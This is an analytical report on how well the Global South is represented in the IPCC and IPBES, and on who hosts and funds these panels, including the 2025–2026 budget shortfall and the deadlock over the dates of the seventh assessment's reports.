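Delegates' stamina and travel budgets also affected the result. The Nairobi session needed more than 45 rounds of paper voting, many lasting an hour or longer, and ended at 12:55 a.m. on Saturday. By then, many delegates from developing countries had left to catch flights. The run-off for chair drew 159 valid votes, and the last ballot, for a seat on the emissions inventory task force, drew 81.

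## How well is the Global South represented, and what holds it back?

Many delegates from developing countries had gone home before the last ballots in Nairobi. Scientists from these countries are better represented among the IPCC's authors, but how well depends on the measure. Three figures are used for the seventh assessment, all based on the same list of 664 people.

| Who counts | Source | Share |
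|---|---|---|
| People from developing countries and countries with economies in transition | IPCC | 51% |
| Citizens of Global South countries | Tandon | About 50% |
| People who work at institutions in the Global South | Tandon | 42% (280 people) |

The two sources define the South differently. Tandon counts North America, Europe, Japan, Australia and New Zealand as the Global North and everywhere else as the South. The IPCC's category also includes economies in transition, which are mostly former communist states, so a Ukrainian would normally count towards the IPCC's figure but not Tandon's. Both definitions include some rich countries, such as Singapore, which holds one of the IPCC's developing-country co-chair posts.

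Migration explains the difference between Tandon's two figures. Of the 59 authors who work in the United Kingdom, 28 are citizens of other countries, including Kenya and Chile. Nine of the 29 Indian citizens work outside India. Some authors move the other way. Thirteen are based at institutions in Saudi Arabia, one of them at the oil company Saudi Aramco, but only five are Saudi citizens.

Neither country of origin nor country of residence is clearly the right measure. A Kenyan in London may know Kenya's problems well, but has a British salary, library and professional network. In *Back to basics for the IPCC*, Slade, Pathak and colleagues (2024) draw on their years as IPCC support staff and ask whether someone born in the South who has lived in the North for many years still represents their country of birth. They call this a sensitive question for those who select authors, and do not offer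 a rule.

All three percentages also hide large differences within the South. Europe has more than 200 authors in the seventh assessment and Africa about 70, not many more than the United Kingdom alone. Ten authors work at the University of Cape Town, equal to about a seventh of the African total. China has 29 authors, fewer than Australia. In the sixth assessment, countries the World Bank classed as low or lower-middle income supplied only 14 per cent of authors, although that group includes India. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, said in African Arguments' *We're not quite there yet* (2024) that the IPCC was aiming for a 50/50 balance between developed and developing countries, and that it now also had to stop a few countries from dominating their regions.

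### The trend since 1990

Tandon (2023), in *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades*, counted authors by where they worked. In the first assessment, published in 1990, 11 per cent were based in the Global South, and about 20 countries took part. By the sixth, the Global South's share had risen to 38 per cent and the number of countries to 87, while the American share had fallen from almost 30 per cent to about 10 per cent. The early figures are approximate because the secretariat kept no proper records of authors for the first three assessments.

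The 38 per cent for the sixth assessment and the 42 per cent for the seventh are not strictly comparable, because the 2023 analysis counted Japan in the South and the Pacific islands in the North, while the 2025 analysis did the opposite. Japan has supplied 175 authors over the years and the Pacific islands about two dozen, so the older definition made the South look better represented. The increase between the two assessments was therefore probably larger than four percentage points. The share rose from 44 to 51 per cent by the IPCC's own definition.

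Progress has been slowest in Working Group I, which covers physical science. In the fifth assessment, 68 per cent of its 255 authors came from Europe and North America, according to Quartz's *Who are the IPCC scientists*. Working Group I still has the lowest share of Southern authors of the three groups, and Working Group II, which covers impacts, now has the highest. Slade and colleagues note that the 2019 special report on land was the first IPCC report with a majority of authors from developing countries.

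The rules explain part of the increase. In 1993 the IPCC began to require at least one lead author from a developing country in every chapter. The current wording adds "and normally two or more", which is still a low minimum for a team of about fifteen. The aim of equal numbers is customary and is not in the rules.

### Where the gap arises

The IPCC's *Report by Working Group III* (2025) makes it possible to compare nominations with selections for the group that covers mitigation.

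| Origin | Nominees | Selected | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing countries and economies in transition | 590 | 113 | 19% |
| All other countries | 621 | 109 | 18% |
| Total | 1,211 | 222 | 18% |

Nominees from developing and transition countries were selected at a slightly higher rate than other nominees, so in this group the gap in representation did not arise at selection. The countries in the IPCC's category have more than four-fifths of the world's people but supplied only 49 per cent of the nominees. For their share of those selected to approach their share of population, they would need far more nominations or a much higher success rate than other countries.

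Selectors may have considered geography even though the success rates were similar. *(How) Does Diversity Still Matter for the IPCC?* (Standring and Lidskog, 2021) quotes an insider's account of an earlier selection. The selectors first held a vote meant to identify the best-qualified scientists. Support staff then proposed people to improve regional balance and other kinds of diversity, bringing the teams to about 80 per cent of full size. The remaining places went to people from missing disciplines. If Working Group III had chosen by publication record alone in 2025, the success rate for developing countries might well have been lower.

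Working Group III also contributed little to the IPCC's recent progress. It had 109 authors from developing and transition countries in the sixth assessment and has 113 in the seventh. Nearly all of the overall increase came from the other two groups, where the combined share of authors from these countries rose from roughly 42 to 51 per cent.

### Why there are few nominations

The IPCC identified most of the obstacles at the start. In 1990 its special committee on developing countries named five: too little information, poor communication, too few people, institutional difficulties and lack of money. The committee ended with the first assessment, but authors who spoke to Tandon more than thirty years later described much the same problems.

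Slade and colleagues report that many governments still nominated nobody for the sixth assessment. One African author told Tandon that they applied through their national focal point, never heard back and had to go through an observer organisation instead. Focal points that do respond may nominate the wrong people. One of Standring and Lidskog's interviewees said that some countries nominate senior men "who often don't know anything about climate change". Another described looking for better nominations in Africa and telling bureau members about important researchers whose academic scores were lower because research works differently there. The regional webinars of 2025 had a similar purpose, but the IPCC has not published figures showing whether they produced more applicants.

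The number of qualified applicants is also limited, and even a responsive focal point can do little about that. The United States spends more than 2.5 per cent of its national income on research, while no country in sub-Saharan Africa spends more than 1 per cent. Izidine Pinto, a climate scientist from Mozambique who wrote for Working Group I, told Tandon that bureaus look at publication records and that African scientists are less likely to have papers in leading journals.

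Many scientists from the South also train or make their careers in the North. Emilio Lèbre La Rovere, a Brazilian who worked on three assessments, did his PhD in France and entered climate research through French colleagues. He used to joke that climate change was his hobby, because he received no Brazilian money for his IPCC work.

A scientist with ties to both the Global North and South can sometimes choose where to apply. Yamina Saheb, an energy analyst with French and Algerian citizenship who lives in Paris, first approached the French focal point. It warned her that competition would be extremely tough, and on its advice she applied through Algeria, with French support. The bureau selected her. The arrangement was within the rules, and Saheb had the relevant expertise, but a count by citizenship records her as an Algerian author although she works in France.

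### What authors face after selection

The best figures on authors' difficulties come from a survey by an IPCC task group on gender, which Tandon summarises. The group wrote to about 1,520 people who had worked on IPCC reports, and 533 replied. The most common obstacles were:

- lack of time (55 per cent)
- childcare (33 per cent)
- lack of confidence to challenge others (32 per cent)
- trouble getting access to computers or research materials (31 per cent)
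- too little financial support from their own country (31 per cent)
- limited writing skills (24 per cent).

These percentages combine authors from rich and poor countries, and only 9 per cent of the replies came from Africa, so the figures probably understate problems that money can solve, such as access to journals. The survey also left out anyone who had never obtained a place.

The IPCC works in English. Only 65 per cent of respondents agreed that people from developing countries could contribute fully, and 76 per cent agreed that colleagues with weak English received respect. IPCC authors may cite work in any UN language, but Saheb said that in practice almost everything is in English. A study published only in Spanish or Arabic may therefore go unread even if it is the best evidence on its region.

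Saheb considered journal paywalls the biggest obstacle for Southern authors. Authors whose universities cannot afford subscriptions cannot read much of the research their chapter has to assess. The UN Environment Programme gives some authors access, but Saheb found the process very complicated. The IPCC (2026) recorded efforts over the previous two years to give authors from developing countries wider access.

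Most authors do their IPCC work unpaid, on top of a full-time job. Debra Roberts, who co-chaired Working Group II in the sixth assessment, told Tandon that as delays mounted, participation fell most among those "under pressure with the least resources". These were often people from the South who had less money and less help caring for children or elderly relatives. Slade and colleagues found that the long hours were harder on women, younger academics, parents and Southern authors. Selection figures do not show this drop in participation, because authors who stop contributing halfway through are still counted.

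Money for travel seems to be a smaller problem for authors than it once was. The IPCC's trust fund helps pay for authors from developing countries, and Prabir Patra, an Indian scientist who works in Japan, said that authors from the South almost always receive full or partial funding. That support depends on governments' voluntary contributions. Online meetings avoid travel costs, but time zones can be awkward and authors in some countries can't use tools such as Google Docs.

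### Who is in the room when governments decide

Governments face similar constraints in the plenary. A large delegation can cover several negotiations at once and replace people when they tire, but a lone delegate can do neither. That delegate may also have to leave before the talks end because the government cannot afford to change the flight.

According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 300 government delegates from 124 of the IPCC's 195 member countries attended the plenary in Hangzhou in February 2025. It ran past its scheduled end, and many of the smallest delegations, mostly from small island states and the least developed countries, left before the others took the final decisions. Small delegations also left early in Addis Ababa in October 2026, although that session ended without agreement on the timetable or the budget. Ligaiula (2026), in *Chair Skea warns against excluding vulnerable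 nations from IPCC decisions*, reports that talks overran and many delegates from vulnerable countries had to go home. Skea called the participation of these and all other governments "essential".

The IPCC session resumed online in December to settle the budget for 2027. More than 30 African governments had warned the secretariat beforehand of unreliable electricity and internet connections, time differences and a lack of suitable places to take part. Hamid Abakar Souleymane, a negotiator from Chad, told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten African countries were able to join. The IPCC has 54 African members, so by his count more than four-fifths of them were absent.

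Because the IPCC works by consensus, a single state can hold up a text. A small state therefore loses more influence by missing the final night of an IPCC session than by missing a vote in the UN General Assembly, where it could rarely change the result alone.

Developing countries disagree about how to make participation easier. Governments that want a later timetable for the seventh assessment, including China and India, argue that it would ease the burden of reviewing drafts and let more people take part. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) notes that the least developed countries and the small island states want all three reports finished by 2028. These governments have some of the smallest staffs and would presumably gain most from extra time, but they appear to care more about having a report in time for the global stocktake. Their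 position makes it harder for larger countries to present delay as a favour to the weakest, though it does not refute the argument about workload.

### IPBES and Indigenous knowledge

IPBES guarantees regional balance more firmly in its leadership. Each UN region has the same number of seats on its Multidisciplinary Expert Panel, so Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean together hold 15 of the 25. Equal seats have not been enough to produce balanced groups of experts. *Engaging diverse experts in a global environmental assessment* (Timpte et al., 2018) found that participation in the first IPBES work programme fell short of the platform's own aims on region, gender and discipline.

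More recent IPBES assessments raise the same counting problems. The 2019 global assessment had 145 authors from 50 countries, but these totals do not show how many came from each country. Two of its three co-chairs, Sandra Díaz and Eduardo Brondízio, were born in South America. Díaz works in Argentina, but Brondízio works at Indiana University in the United States, so the number of co-chairs from the South falls from two to one if they are counted by workplace instead of origin.

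IPBES has done more than the IPCC to include Indigenous and local knowledge, meaning what communities have learned from living in a place and often pass on by word of mouth. It has a task force for this, and in 2017 its member governments approved a procedure for using such knowledge in assessments. The procedure has authors discuss the main questions early with Indigenous peoples and local communities, hold workshops with them and invite their comments on drafts. This gives people without academic publications a way to contribute, although the authors still decide what goes into the text.

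The IPCC mostly assesses published literature, which leaves less room for unwritten knowledge. The International Institute for Environment and Development, a research organisation based in London, describes a "near absence" of Indigenous lead authors in the IPCC (IIED, 2026). Non-Indigenous scholars therefore make the main decisions about content and framing. The institute blames a lack of dedicated funding and language support, among other things. It says the few Indigenous climate scholars who do take part are chronically overcommitted. Inviting them to more panels would add to their workload. The institute also argues that short deadlines leave too little time to build trust with communities.

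### Presence and influence

Authors on a chapter team have different roles, and coordinating lead authors have the most responsibility for the result, so a place on the team does not guarantee influence over the chapter. Standring and Lidskog found that author teams had become more diverse over time, but that the senior positions only partly reflected this. Chapters usually pair a coordinating lead author from a developed country with one from a developing country, which protects regional balance in that role more than it protects other kinds of diversity.

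Participation inside the teams is harder to measure. Roberts told Tandon that better numbers were very different from "having agency once you're in the room". She explained that in some cultures it is inappropriate to dominate a conversation, so people wait to be invited to speak. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, a French climate scientist who co-chaired Working Group I, saw this in early meetings of her authors. Those who had grown up in Europe or the United States felt free to interrupt and disagree, while others considered this rude. She hired a company to train the authors to work together and found the training so useful that she wanted it to be compulsory, at least for the bureau.

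*Adverse Climate*, an essay based on experiences in the sixth assessment, gives a harsher account. It collects stories from authors who felt that colleagues had marginalised them, particularly in Working Group II, and argues that better diversity figures can hide unchanged power relations. In *Diversity in IPCC author's composition does not equate to inclusion*, Caretta and Maharaj (2024) draw on their own experience to make a related argument. Shobha Maharaj also led the essay, so the two texts are not independent, and personal accounts cannot show how common such treatment was. But Working Group II now has the highest share of Southern authors, so if the complaints are typical, diversity figures are a poor guide to how a team works.

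Some veterans are less sympathetic and say that only half of an author team contributes meaningfully, hinting that the other half comes from the South. An author may be silent because of a weak grasp of the subject, but also because of poor English, a failed internet connection or a loud colleague, and a chair who expects little from someone may not ask. One of Standring and Lidskog's interviewees had talked to some of the "very loud voices", who said they were in a panic about the deadline and felt they had to push things through.

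A better test of influence would be to compare drafts and count how often each author's text and comments survived into the final chapter. For the plenary, a similar test would be to record who spoke and whose wording delegates accepted. Attendance and job titles are much weaker evidence, though they set an upper limit on influence because a delegation that has left cannot speak.

The IPCC is now trying to improve how its teams work. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), training on inclusion began in December 2025 at the first joint meeting of the seventh assessment's lead authors. The consultancy EY is contracted to provide more training for authors, the bureau and staff. This may help chairs notice who has not spoken, but it will not cover costs such as journal subscriptions.

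### Is regional balance worth having?

Supporters of regional balance make two main arguments. The first is about fairness and trust. Bolin warned that developing countries would not believe an assessment in which they had taken no part. Climate change will harm many countries that did little to cause it, and their governments have reason to distrust a report written entirely by scientists from the countries that contributed most to it.

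The other argument is that a broader team produces a better assessment. Masson-Delmotte told Tandon that nobody knows the scientific literature of every region, and that a diverse group is less prone to groupthink. She thought this applied "even for the physics of climate". The IPCC uses both arguments. Its stated reasons for regional balance, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, are to avoid bias towards any country's perspective and to ensure that "questions of importance to particular regions are not overlooked".

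The usual objection to balance is that each place given for it could have gone to a better-qualified scientist. One of Standring and Lidskog's interviewees said that the right six white European men could write "a very good report" on any aspect of climate change, but thought it would have only a fraction of the impact because nobody would see it as representative. On this view, balance improves a report's reception but may do little for its quality.

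There is some evidence that regional balance can conflict with expertise. Slade and colleagues say that decisions about balanced teams in the sixth assessment could be slow and contentious, especially when region, gender, experience and expertise favoured different candidates. Governments sometimes renominated authors who had contributed nothing before, and bureau members either did not know this or accepted it because they needed someone from that region. Authors who do no work leave more for everyone else and do not usefully represent their region.

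However, the objection is weaker than it looks in Working Group III. The bureau had 590 nominees from developing and transition countries for the 113 places they received, more than five for each place, so it could be selective overall, even if some specialisms had few candidates. Citation counts, which bureaus use to compare nominees, also partly reflect the wealth of a scientist's university and the advantage of writing in English. Someone who knows the research on farming in the Sahel, including work available only in French, may have a modest citation record and still be the best person to assess it.

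Some insiders accept that certain authors are less qualified at first but still defend selecting them. One told Standring and Lidskog that IPCC authors join international networks that help them publish in leading journals later. In the gender task group's survey, 80 per cent of respondents said the work had brought them professional connections. These benefits are a good reason to include promising scientists, but an assessment also has to be accurate when it is published. Including newcomers works best when they join experienced colleagues who have time to help, and many authors in the sixth assessment did not have that time.

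## Who hosts and pays for a panel, and does that bring influence?

The IPCC's secretariat works in the WMO's building in Geneva, and the WMO holds the panel's money. The IPCC (2025) budget paper records that the WMO and UNEP supply the secretariat's two most senior posts.

A panel can save money by using a larger organisation's services, but the host can change the terms. From 2026 the WMO is charging the IPCC 300,000 Swiss francs (CHF) a year for administrative services that it used to provide free. A franc is worth a little more than a US dollar. The WMO paid CHF 125,000 into the IPCC's trust fund in the first half of 2025. At that rate it will pay in CHF 250,000 a year, which is less than it will charge.

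A host can also affect who runs a panel's secretariat. Abdalah Mokssit, the IPCC's secretary since 2016, retired in 2026, and the WMO's deputy secretary-general, Ko Barrett, filled in as interim secretary. Barrett submitted the paper on report dates that governments received before the Addis Ababa session, but on behalf of the IPCC's chair, and other people had proposed the dates in it. Nothing here suggests that the WMO steered the science. There is more evidence of hosts harming panels by neglect than by interference. UNSCEAR fared worse than the IPCC in 2018, when it postponed its session partly because UNEP had failed to appoint a Secretary.

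Governments voted to put the IPBES secretariat in Bonn when they met in Panama City in April 2012 to found the platform, choosing it over several rivals, including Nairobi. Germany has built Bonn up as a UN city since the government moved to Berlin, and the secretariat of the UN climate convention was already there. Germany offered IPBES offices on the same campus and promised regular contributions. UNEP administers the secretariat, but the staff answer only to the IPBES plenary on the substance of their work. Hosting brings Germany jobs and prestige, but no extra vote and no reserved seat on the Multidisciplinary Expert Panel.

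### Support units and the American contract

Technical support units give a host country a closer connection to the science, because their staff work directly with the co-chairs. Twelve governments support these units in the current cycle, including China and France for Working Group I and Singapore and the Netherlands for Working Group II. These four are the co-chairs' own countries, as one would expect from the election rules.

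Japan has been the most persistent host. It pays for the unit that supports the task force on national emissions inventories, which writes the methods countries use to count their greenhouse gases. The IPCC's accounts list about CHF 41 million for this purpose up to 2024, nearly seven times what Japan has given to the general trust fund. A Japanese expert has co-chaired the task force in every cycle since at least 2002. Governments elect the co-chairs, so Japan's money alone did not secure the post, but few other countries could have offered such stable support.

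A unit that relies on one government can lose its staff overnight. Working Group III had spread its unit over several countries, and the American part worked under a contract with the US Global Change Research Program. That contract ended in February 2025, weeks before the call for authors. According to the IPCC, the co-chairs then rebuilt the missing capacity elsewhere:

- a head of science, based in Germany, started in May
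- the co-chairs created two operations posts in Luxembourg in August
- a senior science officer was due to start at a university in Malaysia in October, in a post advertised before the American contract ended.

The unit still compiled the author nominations on time, and the selection went ahead as planned. The loss was disruptive but not crippling, partly because the unit had staff in other countries. It might have closed if all its staff had been in Washington. Another reason was that Australia, Germany, Luxembourg, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden were willing to help pay for the unit.

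### Who has paid for the IPCC

The IPCC's trust fund pays for travel support and much of the cost of the secretariat, translation and publication. The budget paper lists each donor's contributions from 1989 to 30 June 2025, which total CHF 177.2 million.

| Contributor | CHF million | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 53.4 | 30% |
| European Union | 12.6 | 7% |
| Secretariat of the UN climate convention | 12.5 | 7% |
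| Germany | 12.1 | 7% |
| France | 11.3 | 6% |
| Norway | 9.7 | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 7.9 | 4% |
| Japan | 6.1 | 3% |
| Russia | 0.30 | 0.2% |
| China | 0.29 | 0.2% |
| Kenya | 0.03 | 0.02% |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.0165 | 0.01% |
| India | None listed | – |

These figures cover cash paid into the general fund, so they leave out Japan's payments for its support unit, China's support for Working Group I and the cost of hosting plenaries. China has therefore contributed more to the IPCC than the CHF 0.29 million it paid into the fund. Saudi Arabia paid all of its CHF 16,500 before 2010.

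The American share of contributions had already fallen from almost 45 per cent in 2016 to 27 per cent in 2024, before the United States announced that it would leave. The budget also came under pressure before the withdrawal, although Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) links the two. Contributions fell from CHF 8.8 million in 2023 to 5.3 million in 2024, mostly because the European Union's recorded contribution dropped from 3.1 million to about 40,000. The accounts sometimes record a multi-year pledge all at once, which exaggerates such swings. Even so, spending exceeded contributions in 2024, when the United States was still paying CHF 1.4 million.

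The fund did worse in 2025, when it received CHF 3.8 million in contributions and spent CHF 6.9 million, according to preliminary figures in the secretariat's fundraising paper, IPCC (2026). No American payment had arrived by the end of June 2025. Contributions fell from their 2024 level by about the amount of the missing American money, so other donors as a group had not made up the difference. The fund's cash balance fell from CHF 17.8 million to CHF 14.7 million over the year.

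### How long the money will last

Costs rise in the second half of an assessment, when authors meet more often and governments approve the reports. The budget paper allows CHF 70,000 for each day of a plenary and CHF 4,000 for each trip the fund pays for, plus 17 per cent for contingencies. Travel support for 76 people to attend a meeting therefore costs about CHF 356,000.

The secretariat modelled three levels of spending for 2026 to 2029. It also set aside CHF 5 million for an orderly closure of the IPCC.

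| Spending over four years | What would change | Yearly income needed to keep CHF 5m in reserve | Result if income stays at CHF 3.8m |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHF 32.9m, roughly as budgeted | Meetings stay in person | CHF 5.8m | Fund empty by the end of 2028 |
| CHF 26.2m, significant cuts | From 2027 most meetings other than plenaries go online; only summaries and glossaries get translated | CHF 4.1m | CHF 3.7m left at the end of 2029 |
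| CHF 17.4m, severe cuts | From 2027 every meeting goes online; no editing, translation or printing of the new reports | CHF 1.9m | CHF 12.5m left at the end of 2029 |

If nothing changes, the fund would drop below its closing-down reserve in the second half of 2027 and run out around when the reports are due. Severe cuts would solve the financial problem, and the IPCC did finish its sixth assessment partly online during the pandemic. But the cuts would fall hardest on governments with poor internet connections and on readers who need a translation.

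At the Bangkok plenary in March 2026, South Korea promised to double its contribution and Sweden to raise its own by 150 per cent. Based on what the two countries had paid by mid-2025, these increases would bring in about CHF 250,000 a year. The IPCC needs an extra CHF 2 million a year to pay for the cycle as budgeted, even if it runs its savings down to the minimum. Britain said it was reviewing its contribution, and the European Union warned the IPCC not to assume that past donors would keep giving the same amounts.

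### The dispute over report dates

While the IPCC's savings shrank, it was unclear when the panel would need them, because governments could not agree on a timetable for its reports. In Istanbul in January 2024, they decided which reports to write in the seventh assessment but not when the three main ones should appear. They again failed to agree on dates in Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima, Bangkok and Addis Ababa. By the Lima session in October 2025, "once-routine" matters had become "deeply controversial and time-consuming", according to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is ‘unprecedented’ in IPCC history* (2025).

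The dispute is over whether the reports on impacts and mitigation must both appear before the global stocktake ends at a climate summit in late 2028. The timing of the physical science report is largely agreed, with all the leading proposals putting it in April or May 2028.

Many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports in time for the stocktake, which is meant to guide governments' next emissions targets and their decisions on climate finance. The following stocktake is not due until 2033. The Netherlands argued in Bangkok that missing the stocktake would make the reports much less relevant to policy, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026). Governments might then lack, for example, an agreed view of how far some of the warming could be reversed, according to Varadhan's *Top global climate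 science body suspends meeting without deal on major review* (2026). Hungary added that longer deadlines do not make the process more inclusive and that uncertainty makes it hard to plan the work.

India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and Kenya are the main opponents of fitting the schedule to the stocktake. They have several arguments:

- Developing countries have few officials to review drafts, and reviews of different reports would overlap or follow directly after one another.
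- Authors need time to absorb comments and to take in research from developing countries.
- The IPCC serves governments at every level, so one diplomatic process should not set its pace.
- Its cycles last about seven years and the stocktake comes every five, so the two cannot stay aligned. India said that even if the current reports were ready in 2027, the next set would miss the stocktake of 2033.

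Burundi made the related point that vulnerable states have the most to lose from rushed work, because they may build their adaptation plans on the IPCC's data.

A source in a developed country's government dismissed some of these arguments as "quite obviously quibbling" in The Jakarta Post's *UN climate experts hold tense Bangkok meet* (2026). Saudi Arabia exports oil, so it has an evident interest in delaying a report on how to cut emissions. But that motive does not fit Kenya or Burundi, and the mismatch between the cycles is real. The IPCC had noticed the mismatch by 2017 and considered shortening its cycle to five years, lengthening it to ten with interim updates, or keeping it at seven and writing special reports for each stocktake. The task group that studied these options deadlocked.

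The stocktake's timetable also weakens the case for haste. Its technical phase, in which experts examine the evidence, ends in June 2028. Under the schedule the co-chairs proposed in Lima, only the physical science report would be ready by then. The other two could inform only the political negotiations at the end. Antigua and Barbuda proposed finishing all three between February and April 2028, which would have met the June date but left the authors even less time.

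But delay also has scientific drawbacks. The chair warned in a paper for Addis Ababa that authors might drop out and the literature they had assessed might become dated. Russia called these risks "minimal", according to Bomzan. The risk of losing authors seems hard to dismiss, since they are volunteers with other jobs. On balance, the case for 2028 looks stronger for this cycle, because even late evidence could help the final negotiations, but it does not support tying every future assessment to a stocktake.

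### From Bangkok to Addis Ababa

Delegates spent much of the Bangkok meeting on procedure. Skea had left the dates off the provisional agenda because he saw no sign that governments would change their positions. As a result, some small delegations stayed at home, and others arrived without instructions to negotiate. India, Saudi Arabia and several others insisted on adding them to the agenda. India complained that the inflexibility came from the IPCC's own leaders.

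By Friday there was a draft decision to set up a task group, open to all governments, to work on the dates before the next plenary. India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, China, Kenya and Brazil supported it. This time, supporters of the 2028 dates prevented agreement. Some European governments, along with Chile, Panama and the Cook Islands, rejected the draft, and several of them wanted any discussion to start from the co-chairs' timetable.

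In Addis Ababa in October, Skea presented three schedules and reported a fourth from Antigua and Barbuda. India objected that the paper labelled options with the names of the governments behind them. Negotiators worked at length only on the second-last day, when they produced seven options and cut them to four.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
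| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The second option, a compromise, would deliver two of the three reports before the summit. Governments had argued for almost three years over positions that differed by at most nine or ten months for each disputed report, and they still could not choose. Skea suspended the session on 16 October, calling it a "profound disappointment". Carbon Brief reported that a climate envoy from a Pacific island state called it a "travesty" that a handful of countries kept delaying the reports.

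### How the dates held up the money

A budget has to specify how many author meetings and approval sessions the fund will pay for, which depends on when the reports are due. The IPCC's executive committee anticipated the difficulty at its February 2026 meeting. According to the minutes, IPCC (2026), two co-chairs asked for reassurance that they could plan an author meeting for early 2027 and that it would be funded. Someone also proposed holding the autumn plenary in early September to leave more time for the budget.

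In Bangkok, Saudi Arabia openly linked the budget to the dates, saying that postponing the dates risked leaving the IPCC without an approved budget and that the Panel might do well to consider the two together. The IPCC was indeed left without an approved budget. The warning may also have been a bargaining position, since governments could have agreed to fund a year's work without settling the final dates, as they did in Lima for 2026.

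In Addis Ababa, governments did not approve a budget for the rest of the IPCC's cycle. IPCC scientists then warned of a funding crunch in an open letter, according to *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026). The IPCC's fund had begun the year with CHF 14.7 million, so the immediate danger was a lack of permission to spend it. Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate and contributing author, explained that without an agreed budget the secretariat cannot use the money for its everyday work, author meetings or plenaries.

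Governments met again online from 1 December, and early on 4 December they agreed on a partial budget for 2027. Carbon Brief reported that some had objected to particular proposals because the proposals seemed to favour one set of report dates. Skea called the result a "severe compromise" that avoided a financial "precipice". One participant in a discussion hosted by Carbon Brief had heard that the decision lets work continue until the next plenary, in Singapore in March, but delays other important milestones. If so, governments could face the same financial threat again within months.

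### IPBES's donors

IPBES also depends on voluntary contributions, mostly from European governments. Norway gave by far the most in the early years, and Germany, France, Britain and the European Union have been important donors since. Research institutes and public agencies in several countries host its support units and pay part of the cost. UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, hosts the unit for Indigenous and local knowledge.

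The US withdrawal announced in January 2026 covered IPBES as well as the IPCC. The United States was a founding member of IPBES, but it paid a much smaller share of the budget there than at the IPCC, so the loss should be easier to absorb. The withdrawal still leaves IPBES more dependent on a few European governments, several of which are cutting foreign aid. If two or three of them cut their contributions in the same year, IPBES would lose more than it did from the US withdrawal.

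### What earmarked money buys

Donors can earmark money for a particular activity. The IPCC's revised budget for 2025 included CHF 904,508 from Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and the United States for the Malaysian part of the Working Group III support unit. Norway had also earmarked money for a report on how to count short-lived pollutants such as soot, and the Trottier Family Foundation, a Canadian charity, had earmarked money for the IPCC's climate data centre.

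In each case the donor paid for something the IPCC was already doing. Governments had agreed to the pollutants report in plenary, and they had elected the Malaysian co-chair whose staff needed salaries. An earmark can influence priorities by leaving one activity well funded and another short of money, but it gives the donor no say over who writes a chapter or what the chapter concludes. The money for Malaysia probably made the working group more balanced, because it let a co-chair from a developing country have staff nearby.

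IPBES has stricter rules. Contributions must come without conditions and must not steer its work, and donors generally may not earmark them. The plenary can make exceptions for activities it has already approved, and it must approve any single contribution of more than 300,000 dollars to one activity. These rules make it harder for a rich donor to push a favourite subject, but they may deter donors who will pay only for that subject.

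### Does leaving, or threatening to leave, change anything?

A donor that pays 30 per cent of a panel's costs might expect others to listen when it hints that it could stop paying. The IPCC has lost American funding twice, which allows a rough test of that expectation.

The United States gave just under CHF 2 million in 2016 and nothing in 2017, Donald Trump's first year as president. Other donors almost doubled their recorded contributions in 2017, from CHF 2.4 million to 4.6 million, although some of this was pledged for later years. Switzerland, Norway, Sweden and Britain all gave much more than the year before. In October 2018, with American payments still at a fifth of their old level, the IPCC approved its report on 1.5°C of warming, a limit that would require very deep cuts in emissions. There is no sign that the loss of American money made the IPCC more cautious.

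The second loss has done more damage, because other donors did not make up for it in 2025 and the fund was already in deficit. But the United States has won no visible concession from it. The IPCC appointed dozens of authors based in America, kept Katherine Calvin as co-chair and moved the lost staff posts abroad. A government that stays away also gives up its most useful power, the ability to object at meetings.

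These two cases do not rule out quieter pressure. Officials may avoid a quarrel with a large donor before it makes any threat, and that would leave no record. The United States was the largest donor when it backed Rajendra Pachauri for chair in 2002, and some governments may have considered that when they voted by secret ballot.

### A veto costs nothing

The most effective pressure on the IPCC in recent years came from governments that pay it very little. India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and Kenya have together supplied less than 0.4 per cent of the trust fund since 1989. The plenary decides by consensus, so their objections were enough to block the co-chairs' timetable. The European Union, one of the three largest donors, is only an observer and has no vote of its own, though its member states do. In Bangkok, Saudi Arabia asked the IPCC to reassess even the EU's procedural rights as an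 observer.

The same rule protects poor countries that support the earlier dates. Tonga, which has given 640 francs in total, has as much power to refuse a decision as Germany. Large donors can refuse too, as several did in Bangkok. Consensus therefore favours whichever side minds a stalemate less. Each failed meeting makes the 2028 schedule harder for its supporters to achieve, whereas governments that want 2029 can wait.

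Refusing a budget is much riskier for governments that want a later report than for those that would be content with no mitigation report at all. If the IPCC stopped work, India and Kenya would lose the assessment, which they say they want to be thorough, and the travel support that lets many developing countries attend. This may be why the threat to refuse a budget ended in a partial one.

### Would another source of money be safer?

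In Bangkok the Netherlands suggested using the UN's scale of assessments as a guide to what each country should give. The UN uses this scale to set members' compulsory dues according to their ability to pay. For 2025 to 2027 the United States' share is about 22 per cent and China's is about 20 per cent. China's share of the CHF 8.8 million that the IPCC expected to spend in 2026 would be roughly CHF 1.8 million, about a hundred times what it gave in 2024. Using the scale would be fairer and would reduce the dependence on Europe, but countries would not be obliged to follow it.

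Compulsory dues would in principle be more reliable than voluntary contributions. UNSCEAR draws on the UN's regular budget, so it does not have to appeal to donors every year. But it has still struggled with a small secretariat, and the United States owes the UN large arrears, which shows that compulsory dues are not always paid. The IPCC is not a treaty organisation that can bill its members, so to introduce dues it would need the agreement of governments that now pay little or nothing.

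An endowment could free a panel from annual fundraising, but it would have to be large. If a fund can safely pay out 4 per cent a year, covering the IPCC's 2025 spending would take about CHF 170 million. That is nearly as much as all donors have paid into the trust fund since 1989. The IPCC has tried the idea on a small scale, using its share of the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize to start a scholarship fund for young scientists from developing countries. The scholarship fund held CHF 1.7 million at the beginning of 2025.

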